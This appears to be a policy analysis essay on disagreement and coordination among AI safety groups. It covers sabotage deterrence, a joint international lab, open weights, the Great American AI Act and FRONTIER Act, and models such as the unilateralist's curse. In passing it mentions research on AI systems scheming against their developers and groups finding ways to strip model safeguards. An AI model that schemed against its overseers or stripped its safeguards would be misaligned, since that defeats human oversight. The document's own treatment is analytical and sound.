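*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) argues that powerful states would sabotage a rival's attempt to gain sole control of superintelligence, first with covert cyberattacks and, if those failed, perhaps by bombing data centres. The paper calls this situation Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, by analogy with nuclear deterrence, and argues that it already exists. It recommends that governments stabilise the situation, for instance by clarifying how they would escalate and by building data centres far from cities.

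*Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)* (Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis, 2023) proposes that states develop advanced AI together in a single, highly secure international laboratory. Member states would ban such development everywhere else and share the benefits.

These proposals can coexist. States could run a joint laboratory and still threaten to sabotage any secret one, which would help enforce the ban. Whether the proposals conflict depends on which states belong to the laboratory. If the United States and China both belong, neither has much reason to attack it. If only the United States and its allies belong, China may see the laboratory as the bid for control that sabotage is supposed to prevent.

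Some security measures would also interfere with deterrence, which works only if rivals can find a project and damage it. Hiding or heavily fortifying a laboratory would make that harder. But a laboratory can stop thieves from copying its models without making its buildings safe from attack. Hendrycks and colleagues themselves want better protection against theft, to keep dangerous AI away from terrorists.

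The two proposals do not need the same treaty either, since states can threaten sabotage without signing one. They therefore conflict much less than they first appear to, mostly over a joint laboratory that leaves out a major power.

### Open and restricted model weights

A model's weights are the numbers it learns in training. Anyone who has them can run and modify the model without asking the developer. Mozilla's *Joint Statement on AI Safety and Openness* (2023) acknowledges that open models carry risks but argues that public access and scrutiny make technology safer. It also warns against leaving AI in the hands of a few companies. Some safety research depends on open weights. For example, Cunningham and colleagues used small public models for their sparse-autoencoder experiments.

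Seger, Dreksler and colleagues (2023), in *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models*, agree that openness has large benefits. But they argue that some future models may be too dangerous to open-source, at least at first, because users can remove the safeguards and the developer cannot take the weights back. They suggest releasing such models in stages and giving researchers access by other means.

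A developer cannot both release and withhold the same model's weights, but it can release its weaker models and restrict its stronger ones. Much of the dispute is about how capable a model must be before it is restricted.

Open release interferes with restriction far more than the reverse. If nine developers restrict their models and a tenth releases an equally capable one, a criminal can use that one. The other nine developers' restrictions don't stop researchers from studying the open model.

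A government can restrict a model this year and permit its release next year, but it cannot reverse a release. This is a reason to restrict a model first when nobody yet knows how dangerous it is. Supporters of openness can reply that a few companies may become harder to challenge while the restriction lasts.

### The Great American AI Act

A national safety law and state safety laws can be in force together, as federal and state rules on wages and pollution are. They conflict only if the national law overrides the state ones. Supporters of a national law may offer to override state laws in exchange for votes, in which case passing the bill would mean losing those state laws.

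Congress had already fought over this question. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). President Trump responded in December with an executive order that set up a Justice Department task force to challenge such laws in court.

On 4 June 2026 Representatives Lori Trahan, a Democrat from Massachusetts, and Jay Obernolte, a Republican from California, published a discussion draft of the Great American AI Act. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary Great American Artificial Intelligence Act (Discussion Draft)* lists its main duties for developers of the most advanced models with more than $500 million in revenue:

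- They would publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks and follow it.
- Independent auditors, licensed by the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, would check the plan and the company's compliance.
- The companies would report serious safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if someone was in imminent danger of death or serious injury.

Violations could lead to fines of up to $1 million a day. The draft also barred retaliation against employees who reported violations and authorised $100 million a year for the center.

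In return, states would have been unable for three years to enforce laws aimed specifically at AI model development. They could still have regulated how people use AI and applied general laws, such as consumer protection laws. The federal rules on transparency and audits would also have expired after three years unless Congress renewed them, according to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026).

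California, New York and Illinois had the most to lose because they had passed their own safety laws for advanced AI. *Unpacking the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (Hendrix, 2026) cites lawyers who thought the draft borrowed from those laws. The three states would therefore have kept many of the same protections under federal law, but lost the freedom to strengthen them. They would have lost some other rules entirely. Saxena reports that Trahan's office gave the example of a California law requiring developers to publish summaries of their training data. States without safety laws would have gained protections.

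### Why safety groups rejected the draft

Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), a prominent advocacy group for AI safety, immediately opposed the draft. Its president, the former congressman Brad Carson, called preemption a "generational mistake". He said the draft would turn the existing floor on state legislation into a federal ceiling, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). Earlier that week, ARI had started running ads in Massachusetts urging Trahan to oppose a ban on state AI laws.

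In a statement in MeriTalk's *House Lawmakers Unveil AI Draft That Would Preempt Some State Laws*, Carson mainly argued that state legislators had protected families from technology companies for two decades while Congress stalled. The AFL-CIO, the largest American union federation, also rejected limits on the states. Another safety group, the Alliance for Secure AI, praised the sponsors for working across party lines.

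Later in June, 203 state legislators from 42 states signed a letter against the three-year freeze, warning that technology companies would "almost certainly weaponize" it in court (Broadband Breakfast, *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'*, 2026). Their warning counters the argument that the draft left most state powers alone. For example, a state might order chatbots not to encourage children to harm themselves. The state would call this a rule about use, but a company might argue that it could comply only by retraining its model, which would make it a rule about development.

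Leicht, who liked the draft, thinks the groups undervalued what it offered. He complains that ARI's advertisements ignored the safety measures and focused on harms he considered only loosely connected to preemption. One advertisement ended with pictures of a vigil for dead children.

Leicht attributes the rejection to two decisions. The groups chose to wait for better terms, which they expected as states passed more laws and voters paid more attention to AI. They had also joined a broad alliance of unions, child-safety groups, populists from both parties and others to defeat the 2025 moratorium, and most of its members would never exchange state powers for rules about catastrophic risk. Leicht considers both decisions reasonable. He doubts that the draft would have passed even with the groups' support, but fears that their response will discourage other politicians from proposing compromises.

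He is inferring the groups' motives, and ARI has publicly given a simpler reason, that it thought states should be free to respond to new harms. Both explanations can be true, since a group may sincerely object to a clause and also expect to get a better one by waiting.

### From a ceiling to a floor

Trahan and Obernolte introduced a narrower bill, the FRONTIER Act, on 23 July. It covers models trained with more than 10^26 operations, a hundred times the limit in MIRI's proposed treaty, so the treaty would ban the training of every new model the act is meant to regulate.

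The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary FRONTIER Act* (2026) describes a new emergency power that would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend the development or use of a model if it posed an imminent catastrophic risk. A provisional order would last 45 days and a final one 90, and the secretary could renew a final order only after again finding that the model was dangerous. The act would bar federal officials from restricting a model on these grounds in any other way. It would give the government a legal way to stop a particular project, though this is far less than an international halt.

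Trahan changed the bill's treatment of state laws again in November. The table compares the three versions.

| Version | State laws overridden | State laws left in force |
|---|---|---|
| Discussion draft, June | Laws aimed specifically at developing AI models | General laws and rules on use or deployment |
| FRONTIER Act, July | New duties for developers on catastrophic-risk transparency, audits and incident reports | General laws, rules for people who deploy or use AI, protections for minors, and rules on the state's own use of AI |
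| Trahan's revision, November | Laws less protective than the federal one | Laws more protective than the federal one, as well as those listed for July |

The July bill won over some groups. In a release from the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, Daniel Parshall of the Canary Institute for AI Policy praised the sponsors for closing gaps and adding "new teeth". Fathom (2026), a nonprofit that had developed and promoted the idea of licensed independent auditors, also supported it. The main improvement Fathom asked for was to let the government act before a catastrophe became imminent.

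Americans for Responsible Innovation softened its criticism of the bill but did not endorse it. *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes* objects to the remaining preemption and to the lack of any way for employees to report violations. The bill was weaker on employee reporting than the June draft, so waiting had brought the groups a loss as well as gains.

Trahan's November version uses floor preemption. Suppose federal law requires an incident report within 15 days and a state requires one within five. Under the earlier versions, the state could lose its shorter deadline. Under a federal floor, a company would have to report to that state within five days, which would also meet the federal deadline. The two laws would then pass the tests of coexistence and interference.

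Some state laws are harder to compare with the federal law. One might require faster reports but weaker audits. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) raises the question of who would decide whether such a law was more protective. Companies might also ask what they would gain, because they would still face different rules in different states.

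Matt Schruers, who heads a technology trade group, said at a debate in December that the industry's real goal was a consistent national standard. Alan Butler of the Electronic Privacy Information Center answered that Congress should match the strongest state protections (Keith, 2026, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*). If Congress did that, states would have less reason to go further, and companies would have something close to a single standard, though they might not accept one that strict.

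By early December 2026, no version had become law. Trahan had published only a summary of her revision. Obernolte had not agreed to the changes, and Lau and colleagues cite a report that she may go ahead without him. Any bill that Congress does not pass before its term ends in January will have to be reintroduced. Butler and Doug Fiefia, a Utah legislator who took part in the same debate, did not expect a comprehensive federal law within a year.

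The groups that rejected the draft can fairly point out that its treatment of state laws has improved twice. Their opposition may have contributed, but the November change also followed elections in which Democrats won both houses of Congress. The Democrats will have 56 Senate seats, short of the 60 needed to overcome a filibuster on most bills, and Trump can veto what they pass. They may therefore still need Republican votes, and a federal floor offers Republicans less in return.

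Waiting also leaves states open to federal pressure, and keeping their power to pass laws is worth less if the federal government can persuade them not to use it. In February 2026 the White House told a Utah Senate leader that Fiefia's AI safety bill was "unfixable", and the bill died in the state's Senate.

### Conflict as a way to get attention

One explanation for conflicting proposals is that groups get little credit for endorsing someone else's plan, while a new plan of their own may bring them interviews, invitations to testify and something to show donors. The argument about credit in research is similar.

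Suppose five groups promote the same proposal, which has a 30 per cent chance of adoption. If they share the credit equally, each group's expected share is 6 per cent. One group then leaves to promote its own plan, which has a 7 per cent chance of adoption, and the shared proposal's chance falls to 20 per cent. If the government will adopt at most one of them, the chance that it adopts either has fallen from 30 to 27 per cent. But the expected share of the group that left has risen from 6 to 7 per cent.

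These figures are invented, and different figures could give the group a reason to stay. The example shows only that a group can gain by leaving even when its departure makes success less likely for everyone.

The search for attention explains why there are many proposals better than it explains why they conflict. A group can stand out by adopting a neglected idea that doesn't conflict with anyone else's, such as one of Green-Lowe's orphaned policies. The search for attention leads to conflict mainly when groups gain by attacking a rival's plan or exaggerate how much it differs from their own.

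### Conflict as a result of different beliefs

The other explanation is that groups want the same outcome but hold different beliefs about the world. *Advanced AI governance*, a literature review on LawAI's website, traces different approaches to policy to different views about the technology (including how soon advanced AI will arrive and how hard alignment is), who will build and use it, and which government measures are likely to work.

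A calculation shows how this could produce opposite recommendations. Let p be the probability that a superintelligent system built soon would escape human control, whoever built it. If one country has the lead, it builds the system, so the risk of losing control is p.

With an international halt, suppose there is a 30 per cent chance that a rival cheats and builds the system. It would be just as likely to escape control. If it did not, suppose there is a 50 per cent chance that the rival would use it to impose a permanent dictatorship, which is also an existential catastrophe under the broader definition. The risk with a halt is then

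0.3 × [p + 0.5(1 − p)] = 0.15 + 0.15p.

Someone who thinks alignment is very hard might put p at 90 per cent, which gives a 90 per cent risk for a national lead and about 29 per cent for a halt. Someone who puts p at 5 per cent would get a 5 per cent risk for the lead and about 16 per cent for the halt. The first would recommend a halt and the second a national lead, and each would think the other's policy reckless, although both want to reduce the same risk.

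The halt is safer whenever p is above about 18 per cent. If the chance of cheating were 60 per cent instead of 30, p would have to exceed 43 per cent. Two people who agree about alignment can therefore still disagree about the halt because one trusts China less. The calculation assumes that the leading country would never abuse its own system, which many people would dispute.

Similar differences could explain the other conflicts.

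| Choice | Belief that favours the first option | Belief that favours the second |
|---|---|---|
| Threatened sabotage or a joint laboratory | Rival states will not share control, but can detect and damage each other's projects | Rival states can agree to share control |
| Open or restricted weights | A few companies with too much power are the greater danger | People who misuse a released model are the greater danger |
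| A national law that overrides state laws, or keeping those laws | Dangerous AI is close, and Congress may not offer better terms in time | Better terms will come, and states respond faster than Congress |

Some advocates have observed that many more people agree on the risks of AI than on the solutions. One would expect this if support for a proposal depends on several beliefs. Suppose two people have an 80 per cent chance of agreeing on each of four questions: whether AI could cause extinction, how hard alignment is, how fast AI will advance and whom to trust. If their answers are independent, they have an 80 per cent chance of agreeing about the risk but only a 41 per cent chance of agreeing on all four questions. They might still support the same policy for different reasons, so the 41 per cent figure somewhat overstates the difficulty of agreeing on a solution.

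One suggestion is that groups spend more time explaining the risks and less time promoting particular policies. But officials often want a drafted bill, and someone eventually has to choose what goes into it. Telling groups about each other's work may not lead them to agree either, because they also have different funders, principles and interests.

### Evidence that would separate the explanations

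Both explanations predict that groups will disagree, so disagreement alone cannot show which one is right. Researchers could ask policy staff in confidence how hard they think alignment is, how soon they expect superintelligence and how likely they think rivals are to cheat. If those estimates predicted which policies people supported, that would favour the explanation based on beliefs. If people with almost the same estimates promoted conflicting policies, something else would have to be influencing their positions.

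The timing of such a survey would matter because people may join a group that already shares their views, or adopt its views after they arrive. A group known for demanding a halt also has a reason to keep believing that alignment is hard. Researchers would learn more by recording people's estimates before they join a group or draft a proposal, and checking later whether their policies changed when their estimates did.

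An experiment could test more directly whether competition for attention affects how groups judge proposals. Some staff from several groups would judge proposals without knowing who wrote them, and others would judge the same proposals with the names attached. If support fell when a rival's name appeared, concern for credit would be a likely reason, though distrust of the rival could have the same effect. Researchers could also check whether groups that must soon apply for new grants are more likely to publish proposals that contradict existing ones.

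MIRI's history gives some support to the explanation based on beliefs. When it ended its technical programme in 2024, it said that alignment research was very unlikely to succeed in time, and its proposal for a halt follows from that view. Its leaders had been pessimistic about alignment for years before they changed course, although advocacy also brings more publicity than mathematics does.

The dispute over the Great American AI Act is harder to classify. Fathom supported a bill built around its own idea, as a group seeking credit would, but it presumably promoted the idea because it believed in it. ARI's advertisements attracted attention, but ARI softened its criticism when the sponsors narrowed the preemption clause, which suggests that it cared about the bill's content. If Leicht is right about the alliance against the moratorium, ARI also had to consider what its partners would accept.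 That constraint would not show up in a survey of beliefs about alignment or a count of press coverage.

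## Whether the groups should unite behind one position

People who want research groups to unite can mean that the groups should coordinate but stay separate, or that they should consolidate by merging or by adopting one strategy or one spokesman. Several degrees of unity lie between acting alone and merging, and each has its own justification.

| Degree of unity | What each group gives up | Strongest argument for it |
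|---|---|---|
| Sharing plans and findings | Some secrecy | Groups avoid repeating work by accident and judge proposals on fuller evidence |
| Agreeing on limits | The freedom to take certain risks alone | One group's mistake can harm everyone |
| Backing a joint request | Rival requests, at least for a time | Officials have little time to compare options |
| Adopting one strategy or merging | Independent decisions | A single organisation can strike a bargain and keep to it |

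Only the last row of the table describes consolidation, whose main advantage is in bargaining with legislators. A legislator who amends a bill to satisfy one safety group may still face advertisements against her from another, so she gains little by making the change. An organisation that spoke for all the groups could promise her its support and keep that promise.

Separate groups can agree on the text of one bill and still disagree about everything else, so officials' wish for a single drafted bill is a weaker argument for merging than it seems.

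### The unilateralist's curse

The argument for agreeing on limits comes from *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016). The paper considers cases where several people all want what is best for everyone, and any one of them could take a step that affects everyone. If each acts on her own judgement, the most optimistic person decides for the whole group. The more people there are, the more likely that one of them has badly overestimated the benefits.

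One of their examples is the introduction of wild rabbits to Australia. Many settlers could have introduced them, but it took only one. In 1859 the landowner Thomas Austin imported a dozen or two because he thought a few could do little harm, and the rabbits' descendants destroyed large areas of farmland.

If each of n groups independently has probability p of wrongly judging a harmful act to be good, the chance that at least one of them acts is 1 − (1 − p)^n, the same formula used earlier for solving a research question.

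| Groups | Each is wrong 10% of the time | Each is wrong 1% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 1% |
| 5 | 41% | 5% |
| 10 | 65% | 10% |
| 49 | 99% | 39% |

The last row uses the number of policy and advocacy groups in the 2025 count of the field. The curse arises because one mistaken group is enough for the action to go ahead, even though no group in this example is selfish, reckless or inclined towards action.

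The chance of a mistake also depends on how bad the act is. In Bostrom and colleagues' model, each agent's estimate equals the true value plus a random error. If a typical error is 1 and there are five agents, someone carries out an act worth −1 about 58 per cent of the time, but an act worth −2 only 11 per cent of the time. The curse therefore applies most often to acts that are moderately harmful and look defensible.

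The chance of a harmful act also depends on how independently the groups judge. If they had all learned from the same people and always judged alike, the chance would be 10 per cent however many groups there were. Real groups fall somewhere between this case and full independence.

### Dangerous publications and premature bills

The unilateralist's curse describes the publication of dangerous information well. Suppose five groups each discover a way to remove an AI model's safeguards. If four keep quiet but one publishes, the method becomes public and nobody can withdraw it.

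The unilateralist's curse fits lobbying less well. A group can find a sponsor for a badly prepared bill without asking anyone, but only legislators can pass it. Acting alone, the group can do harm only through a failed attempt, which may damage other groups' credibility and lead legislators to avoid the subject for years. Most of this damage is reversible, and Bostrom and colleagues expect the curse to be milder when people can undo a mistake.

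They also describe the reverse case, in which any one member of a group can block something good. Each permanent member of the United Nations Security Council can veto a resolution, so the most pessimistic member decides whether it passes. If each of ten safety groups independently had a 10 per cent chance of wrongly opposing a good compromise, there would be a 65 per cent chance that at least one opposed it. But no safety group has a veto, and a sponsor can ignore one small critic, so this version of the curse applies only to groups whose opposition would be enough to defeat a bill.

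### Three ways to avoid acting alone

Bostrom and colleagues propose a "principle of conformity", under which people in this position become less willing to act alone, just enough to cancel the bias. They suggest three ways to follow the principle.

The simplest way for the groups to reach a common position is to share their evidence and reasoning, which may lead them to agree. However, some disagreements remain after full discussion, and sometimes sharing the information is itself dangerous.

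Alternatively, each group can correct its own estimate. A group that wants to publish should ask what it would believe if every other group in its position had decided against publishing, because its decision only makes a difference in that case. Bidders at auctions do something similar when they lower their bids because the highest bidder has probably overestimated the prize. In one version of the model, where a typical error has size 1, each agent should act only if it estimates the value at more than 0.54 when there are two agents, or more than 1 when there are four. To set these thresholds, agents need to know roughly how many others there are and how accurate everyone's estimates are.

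Groups can also leave the decision to someone else without changing their own minds or, in the paper's words, "comply in action, defy in thought". They might follow an existing law or custom, hold a majority vote, or, if they cannot communicate, imagine how a vote would go. In 1974 American microbiologists agreed to pause research on recombinant DNA until they could discuss its safety. The pause held until a conference at Asilomar in February 1975, which produced guidelines for resuming the work.

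Voting works very well in the simple example. If five groups each have a 10 per cent chance of misjudging a harmful act, there is a 41 per cent chance that at least one does so, but less than a 1 per cent chance that a majority of three or more do.

### When deference blocks good acts

A vote can also block a good idea. Suppose each of five groups has only a 30 per cent chance of recognising that an unfamiliar idea is good. If they act independently, there is an 83 per cent chance that at least one pursues it. If they need a majority, the chance that the idea is pursued falls to 16 per cent.

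Bostrom and colleagues discuss Daniel Ellsberg, who leaked the Pentagon Papers on the Vietnam War. Most people with access to the papers presumably thought he should not leak them, so a vote among them would have stopped him. They reply that people may remember unilateral acts that turned out well and forget those that did not, and that a vote that included the public might have supported Ellsberg. They add that if institutions in the past discouraged dissent too much, the unilateralist's curse may have been useful because it offset that pressure. They suspect that science now has little bias against acting alone, since it gives prizes for originality and for being first.

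The suggestion about including the public raises the question of who should vote. If only groups able to carry out an act vote, they may favour it, because groups that thought it a bad idea never developed the ability. But a wider vote may include people who know little about the subject, and it can't be held if the information must stay secret.

The early history of AI safety supports the objection. David Krueger, an AI professor quoted in Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity*, says most academics regarded work on existential risks from AI as "very fringe" until quite recently. If MIRI had needed the approval of most AI researchers, it would probably not have begun this work. Some critics would answer that the early enthusiasts also helped found the companies now racing to build AI.

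The principle of conformity is meant for acts that affect everyone and that any one group could carry out. It does not require anyone to stop disagreeing, or to seek approval for ordinary research. It supports agreeing on limits, but is far from enough to justify merging.

### Zollman's models of premature agreement

Parallel attempts are useful partly because some of them will fail. The philosopher Kevin Zollman has shown how a community that agrees too quickly may abandon the right attempt. His historical example is research on stomach ulcers (Zollman 2009). Doctors long neglected the correct theory that bacteria cause most ulcers.

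Rosenstock, Bruner and O'Connor (2017), in *In Epistemic Networks, Is Less Really More?*, explain Zollman's original model with a story about doctors. An old drug cures half of all patients. A new one cures 50.1 per cent, but the doctors know only that it is slightly better or slightly worse. In every round, each doctor gives 1,000 patients the drug she thinks is better. She then updates her beliefs using her own results and those of the doctors she is in contact with. If everyone gives up the new drug, nobody learns anything more about it, and the community keeps using the worse treatment.

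Zollman compared a network in which every doctor sees everyone's results with a ring in which each sees only her two neighbours'. The fully connected doctors agreed sooner but were wrong more often. The new drug is only slightly better than the old one, so about 46 per cent of batches of 1,000 patients will make it look worse. A run of such results can persuade all the fully connected doctors to drop the new drug at the same time. In a ring, those results reach only a few doctors, and the others continue to test the new drug.

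Rosenstock and colleagues repeated the simulations with different numbers and found that the ring's advantage is fragile. With ten doctors, the advantage fell below two percentage points when the new drug cured 51 per cent of patients, and disappeared at 52.5 per cent. At that rate, only about 5 per cent of batches are misleading. Large communities also gained little from the ring. With 100 doctors and the original cure rates, the fully connected network reached the right answer 99.12 per cent of the time, after about 20 rounds on average. The ring was always right but took 1,977 rounds.

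Other models give different results. Full communication can work better than partial communication when researchers sometimes test the less popular option, and it also helps when some members of the community are biased and trying to win over the rest. *Conformity in Scientific Networks* (2018) reports that a desire to conform generally makes a community less accurate, though many of its other results change with the model's settings. In *Better than Best*, a community whose members always copy the best available solution may settle too early, while one whose members accept any solution better than their own explores for longer.

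AI safety resembles the cases where the ring helps, because few groups work on any one approach, they have little evidence, and it is hard to tell which approach is better. But Rosenstock and colleagues warn that nobody knows how well these models match real communities.

They also suggest better remedies than withholding data. Some researchers can persist with an unpopular theory, or the field can demand more evidence before rejecting one, while everyone still sees all the results. But persistence can go too far. Zollman, quoted in Concept Cartography's *transient diversity*, says that combining limited information with extreme initial beliefs is worse than either alone, because the disagreement lasts too long.

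Groups can share all their evidence without all acting on it in the same way. When the DeepMind team published its poor results with sparse autoencoders and turned to other work, some researchers elsewhere kept using the method. Their work guards against the possibility that the poor results were misleading.

### Many groups with one reputation

In the models, disagreement is useful for finding the truth. Leicht argues in *Unbundling the AI Safety Pitch* (2025) that it is useful in politics too. He says safety organisations resembled each other more than they resembled anyone else and often acted in lockstep, so outsiders saw one movement and held all of it responsible for what any member did. His example is SB 1047, a California bill on advanced AI that the governor vetoed in 2024. Some groups gambled on it, and in his view most safety organisations suffered when it failed.

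Leicht wants groups to be distinct enough that one can fail without damaging the others. A group that allied with unions over job losses might alarm security officials, while one that stressed terrorism and cyberattacks might put off unions. Two groups that publicly disagreed could pursue one strategy each. He also thinks that groups offering neutral expertise should stay separate from those that campaign, because legislators may dismiss scientists who seem to belong to a campaign. He says climate groups with a clear focus of their own suffered less from the backlash against Extinction Rebellion's disruptive protests.

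His argument seems to conflict with the unilateralist's curse, since more independent groups create more chances for one to blunder. If ten groups each have a 10 per cent chance of causing a scandal in a given year, the effect depends on whether they share a reputation.

| Arrangement | Chance of at least one scandal | Average share of the field damaged | Chance that the whole field is damaged |
|---|---|---|---|
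| Ten groups with separate reputations | 65% | 10% | Almost none |
| Ten groups with a shared reputation | 65% | 65% | 65% |
| One merged organisation | 10% | 10% | 10% |

The table assumes that the merged organisation blunders no more often than one small group. Merging and separating completely do equally well on average, but merging puts the whole field at risk at once. Ten groups that decide separately but share a reputation do far worse than either. If Leicht is right about how outsiders see the movement, the groups are in the worst of these three positions and could improve it by becoming either more united or more distinct.

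He offers little evidence on how officials assign blame. His account comes from watching the movement closely. Researchers could test it by surveying legislative staff on whether one group's conduct had changed their view of another.

### The primary in New York's 12th district

In *The Flood* (2026), Leicht adds that a movement with only a few organisations is an easy target for its opponents. His example is the June 2026 Democratic primary in New York's 12th congressional district. Public First, a network of PACs connected with Americans for Responsible Innovation, supported Alex Bores, a state assembly member who wanted to regulate AI companies. Leading the Future spent heavily to stop him, and another assembly member, Micah Lasher, won. Leicht thinks the fight made Bores better known but achieved little else. He says such contests have frightened candidates away from AI policy, and that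 congressional leaders now encourage members to avoid taking a position.

News reports confirm the result but suggest that it had many causes. With most of the vote counted, Lasher had 39 per cent and Bores 35, according to Jewish Insider's *Micah Lasher, experienced lawmaker with close ties to Jewish community, wins race* (2026). The retiring congressman and the governor supported Lasher, and Michael Bloomberg, a former mayor, spent $10 million to help him. The candidates' views on Israel were also a major issue in the campaign. Nobody knows how Bores would have done without the AI money on either side.

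Leicht's figures are also doubtful. He implies that Bores's supporters spent $19 million. Our Town Downtown's *Micah Lasher Clinches NY-12 Dem Nomination in Crowded Race* puts all super PAC spending on the race at $27 million. If that total includes Bloomberg's $10 million, only $17 million remains for everyone else, including the PACs that opposed Bores. Leicht also calls the primary "low-salience", though it drew national attention.

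His claim that the spending itself became an issue has more support. NPR's *New York primary could forecast future for Democrats* (2026) listed the role of big technology companies in elections among the party's most divisive issues that night.

It is less clear that more PACs would have prevented the fight. Leading the Future exists to discourage regulation, so it had a reason to oppose Bores whoever paid for his advertisements. A variety of PACs would probably do more to help candidates who do not fit the usual image of a safety advocate, such as a Republican who wants to protect advanced AI from foreign spies.

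### Leicht's own counterargument

Leicht opposes consolidation but describes the case for it fairly. Its supporters want the groups to form one PAC and follow one strategy, which is to find the right source of power and commit everything to it. They expect Democrats to lead on technology regulation, and think no Democrat can win by opposing unions, child-safety groups, industry and public opinion all at once. They therefore think donors should support the existing alliance or give their money to another cause.

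Leicht replies that extra money soon stops helping. Groups first need money to persuade some politicians to care and to give them a message that works. After that, more money goes into expensive elections, where opponents can cancel much of its effect. He would rather spend it on reaching politicians nobody has persuaded yet.

Which side is right can depend on how much a strategy's chance of success falls when its funding is halved. Suppose there are two political strategies and only one can work, but nobody knows which. With all the money, the workable one has a 40 per cent chance of passing a law. A movement that puts everything into one strategy has an even chance of choosing the right one, so its overall chance is 20 per cent. If it splits the money equally, the workable strategy always gets half. Splitting is better if half the money still gives that strategy a 30 per cent chance, but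 consolidation is better if the chance drops to 10 per cent because a half-funded campaign cannot win enough votes.

Political campaigns could fit either pattern. A message can reach its first supporters with few resources, as Leicht says, but a bill with 55 votes in the Senate may fail as completely as one with 20. The choice also depends on how sure the movement is about which strategy would work. If it were 90 per cent sure, putting everything into that strategy would give a 36 per cent chance of success and be better than splitting in both cases.

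New organisations also need experienced people, who are scarce. Leicht expects the best political staff to insist on choosing their own tactics, so a donor who wants variety has to accept less control.

### Concentrated funding

Groups can come to think alike without agreeing to unite, because they depend on the same donors. Coefficient Giving alone had given more than $205 million since January 2024 for work on the transition to advanced AI, according to Transformer, which gets most of its money from Coefficient Giving.

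Cremer and Kemp (2021), in *Democratising Risk*, argued that a single outlook, which they called the techno-utopian approach, had dominated the study of existential risk. Its followers believe that a technologically advanced future could contain enormous value, that failing to reach it would be an existential catastrophe, and that humanity has an overwhelming duty to avoid that failure. They thought few people held this combination of views. They accepted that an unusual view may be correct, but thought it risky for a field that affects everyone to rely on just one. They calculated that Open Philanthropy had given $196 million to work on AI risks and $99 million to work on pandemics and biosecurity by December 2021.

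Cremer described the reactions to drafts of the paper in a forum post, also called *Democratising Risk*. More than 20 people reviewed the paper, which went through 28 versions. She wrote that some reviewers, often senior scholars, tried to prevent its publication, largely because they feared it would offend major funders. She did not know whether this fear was justified. She and Kemp lost friends, collaborators and mentors over the paper.

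Several funders replied that they were not hostile to such criticism. One said it would not count against anyone in his grant decisions. Another wrote that whoever had predicted anger from funders did not speak for Open Philanthropy. The head of EA Funds, a smaller grantmaker, said the organization wanted to pay for critiques of popular ideas. Another reader attributed the hostility mainly to the paper being poorly argued, and asked what trying to prevent publication had involved.

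Cremer's post is good evidence that some scholars were afraid, but not that any funder punished a critic. The fear could do harm even if it was mistaken, because people who keep quiet never discover how a funder would have reacted. Public assurances may help, but a grant officer who turns down a critic for poor work may not know how much her own opinions affected that judgement. Cremer wanted deeper changes, including smaller funding bodies, protection for whistleblowers and more bottom-up control over who gets money. In their book chapter *Democratising Risk*, Cremer and Kemp (2024) point out that wealthy donors often also hold advisory positions in the field.

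The charge that AI safety is a "near-monoculture" comes from the philosopher Seth Lazar and Alondra Nelson, a former acting head of the White House science office. In *AI safety on whose terms?* (2023), they called the field's main technical agenda inadequate and wanted more research on how AI systems interact with society. Campos and Schiff trace the monoculture partly to the rationalist community's distinctive norms, such as its preference for settling ethical questions by calculation.

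Transformer describes how this can affect research. Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety, called the surge of interest in one kind of interpretability misguided and attributed it to Anthropic's leaders and associated grantmakers. Critics of research on whether AI systems scheme against their developers noted that a small, overlapping group had written most of the papers, and warned of groupthink.

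The usual defence is that researchers who know each other can start work quickly, without lengthy vetting. Hobbhahn told Transformer that three months at the frontier of AI is like three years elsewhere. Another reply is that the groups disagree too much to be a monoculture, since some want an international halt and others want their own country to stay ahead. But groups can disagree about what governments should do and still share friends, donors and methods.

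Such groups can have the disadvantages of unity without its benefits. They are more likely to make similar mistakes, and outsiders may blame all of them for what one group does. But they have no joint request to make of officials, and nobody has the authority to stop one of them from publishing something dangerous.

According to Leicht, the AI company employees who are becoming rich hold very different political views, but their donations will support the same strategies if they give through the same few organisations. He thinks groups could find donors outside the field by focusing on a narrower subject, such as security or labour, or by aligning themselves with a party.

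### Where unity helps and where it does harm

Groups have the strongest reason to limit their independence when an act is irreversible and any one of them could carry it out. Publishing instructions for making a pathogen meets both conditions. Most research papers and policy proposals meet neither, and requiring groups to consult each other about them would delay useful work and add little safety.

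Pursuing several strategies is most valuable when nobody knows which one is right and the groups can still learn from each other's attempts. It is less valuable once the evidence is clear, or when a deadline is too close to leave time for learning. A single strategy makes sense if the groups are fairly confident that it is right and a divided effort would achieve nothing.

In politics, groups could resolve part of the conflict by developing and testing different proposals while a bill is still far off, then backing one text when a vote approaches. Uniting then would be harder if they had followed Leicht's advice and spent years establishing their differences in public, because opponents would quote their criticisms of each other.

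Groups that think each other's policies would make extinction more likely cannot unite behind one position on any timetable. Supporters of an international halt should not back a national race to superintelligence just to give officials a single request. The two sides could still agree on whistleblower protection or incident reporting.

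## Attempts to divide research and testing among groups

Groups that want opposite policies can still avoid repeating each other's experiments. They have tried several ways to do this, none of which requires them to merge or agree on a strategy.

| Method | Does it show unfinished work? | Does it change what groups gain? | Who keeps it going |
|---|---|---|---|
| Surveys and bibliographies | Rarely | Hardly at all | Small teams, with grants or volunteers |
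| Agreed research priorities | No | Only if funders follow them | Singapore's government and its partners |
| Calls for proposals and pooled grants | Yes, but mostly to the funder | Yes | Donors and governments |
| Shared offices, fellowships and workshops | Yes, to those who attend | A little | Nonprofits, mostly with grants |
| Joint papers and exchanged tests | Yes, to those taking part | A little | The participants, one project at a time |
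| The network of government institutes | Partly, to its members | No | Member governments |

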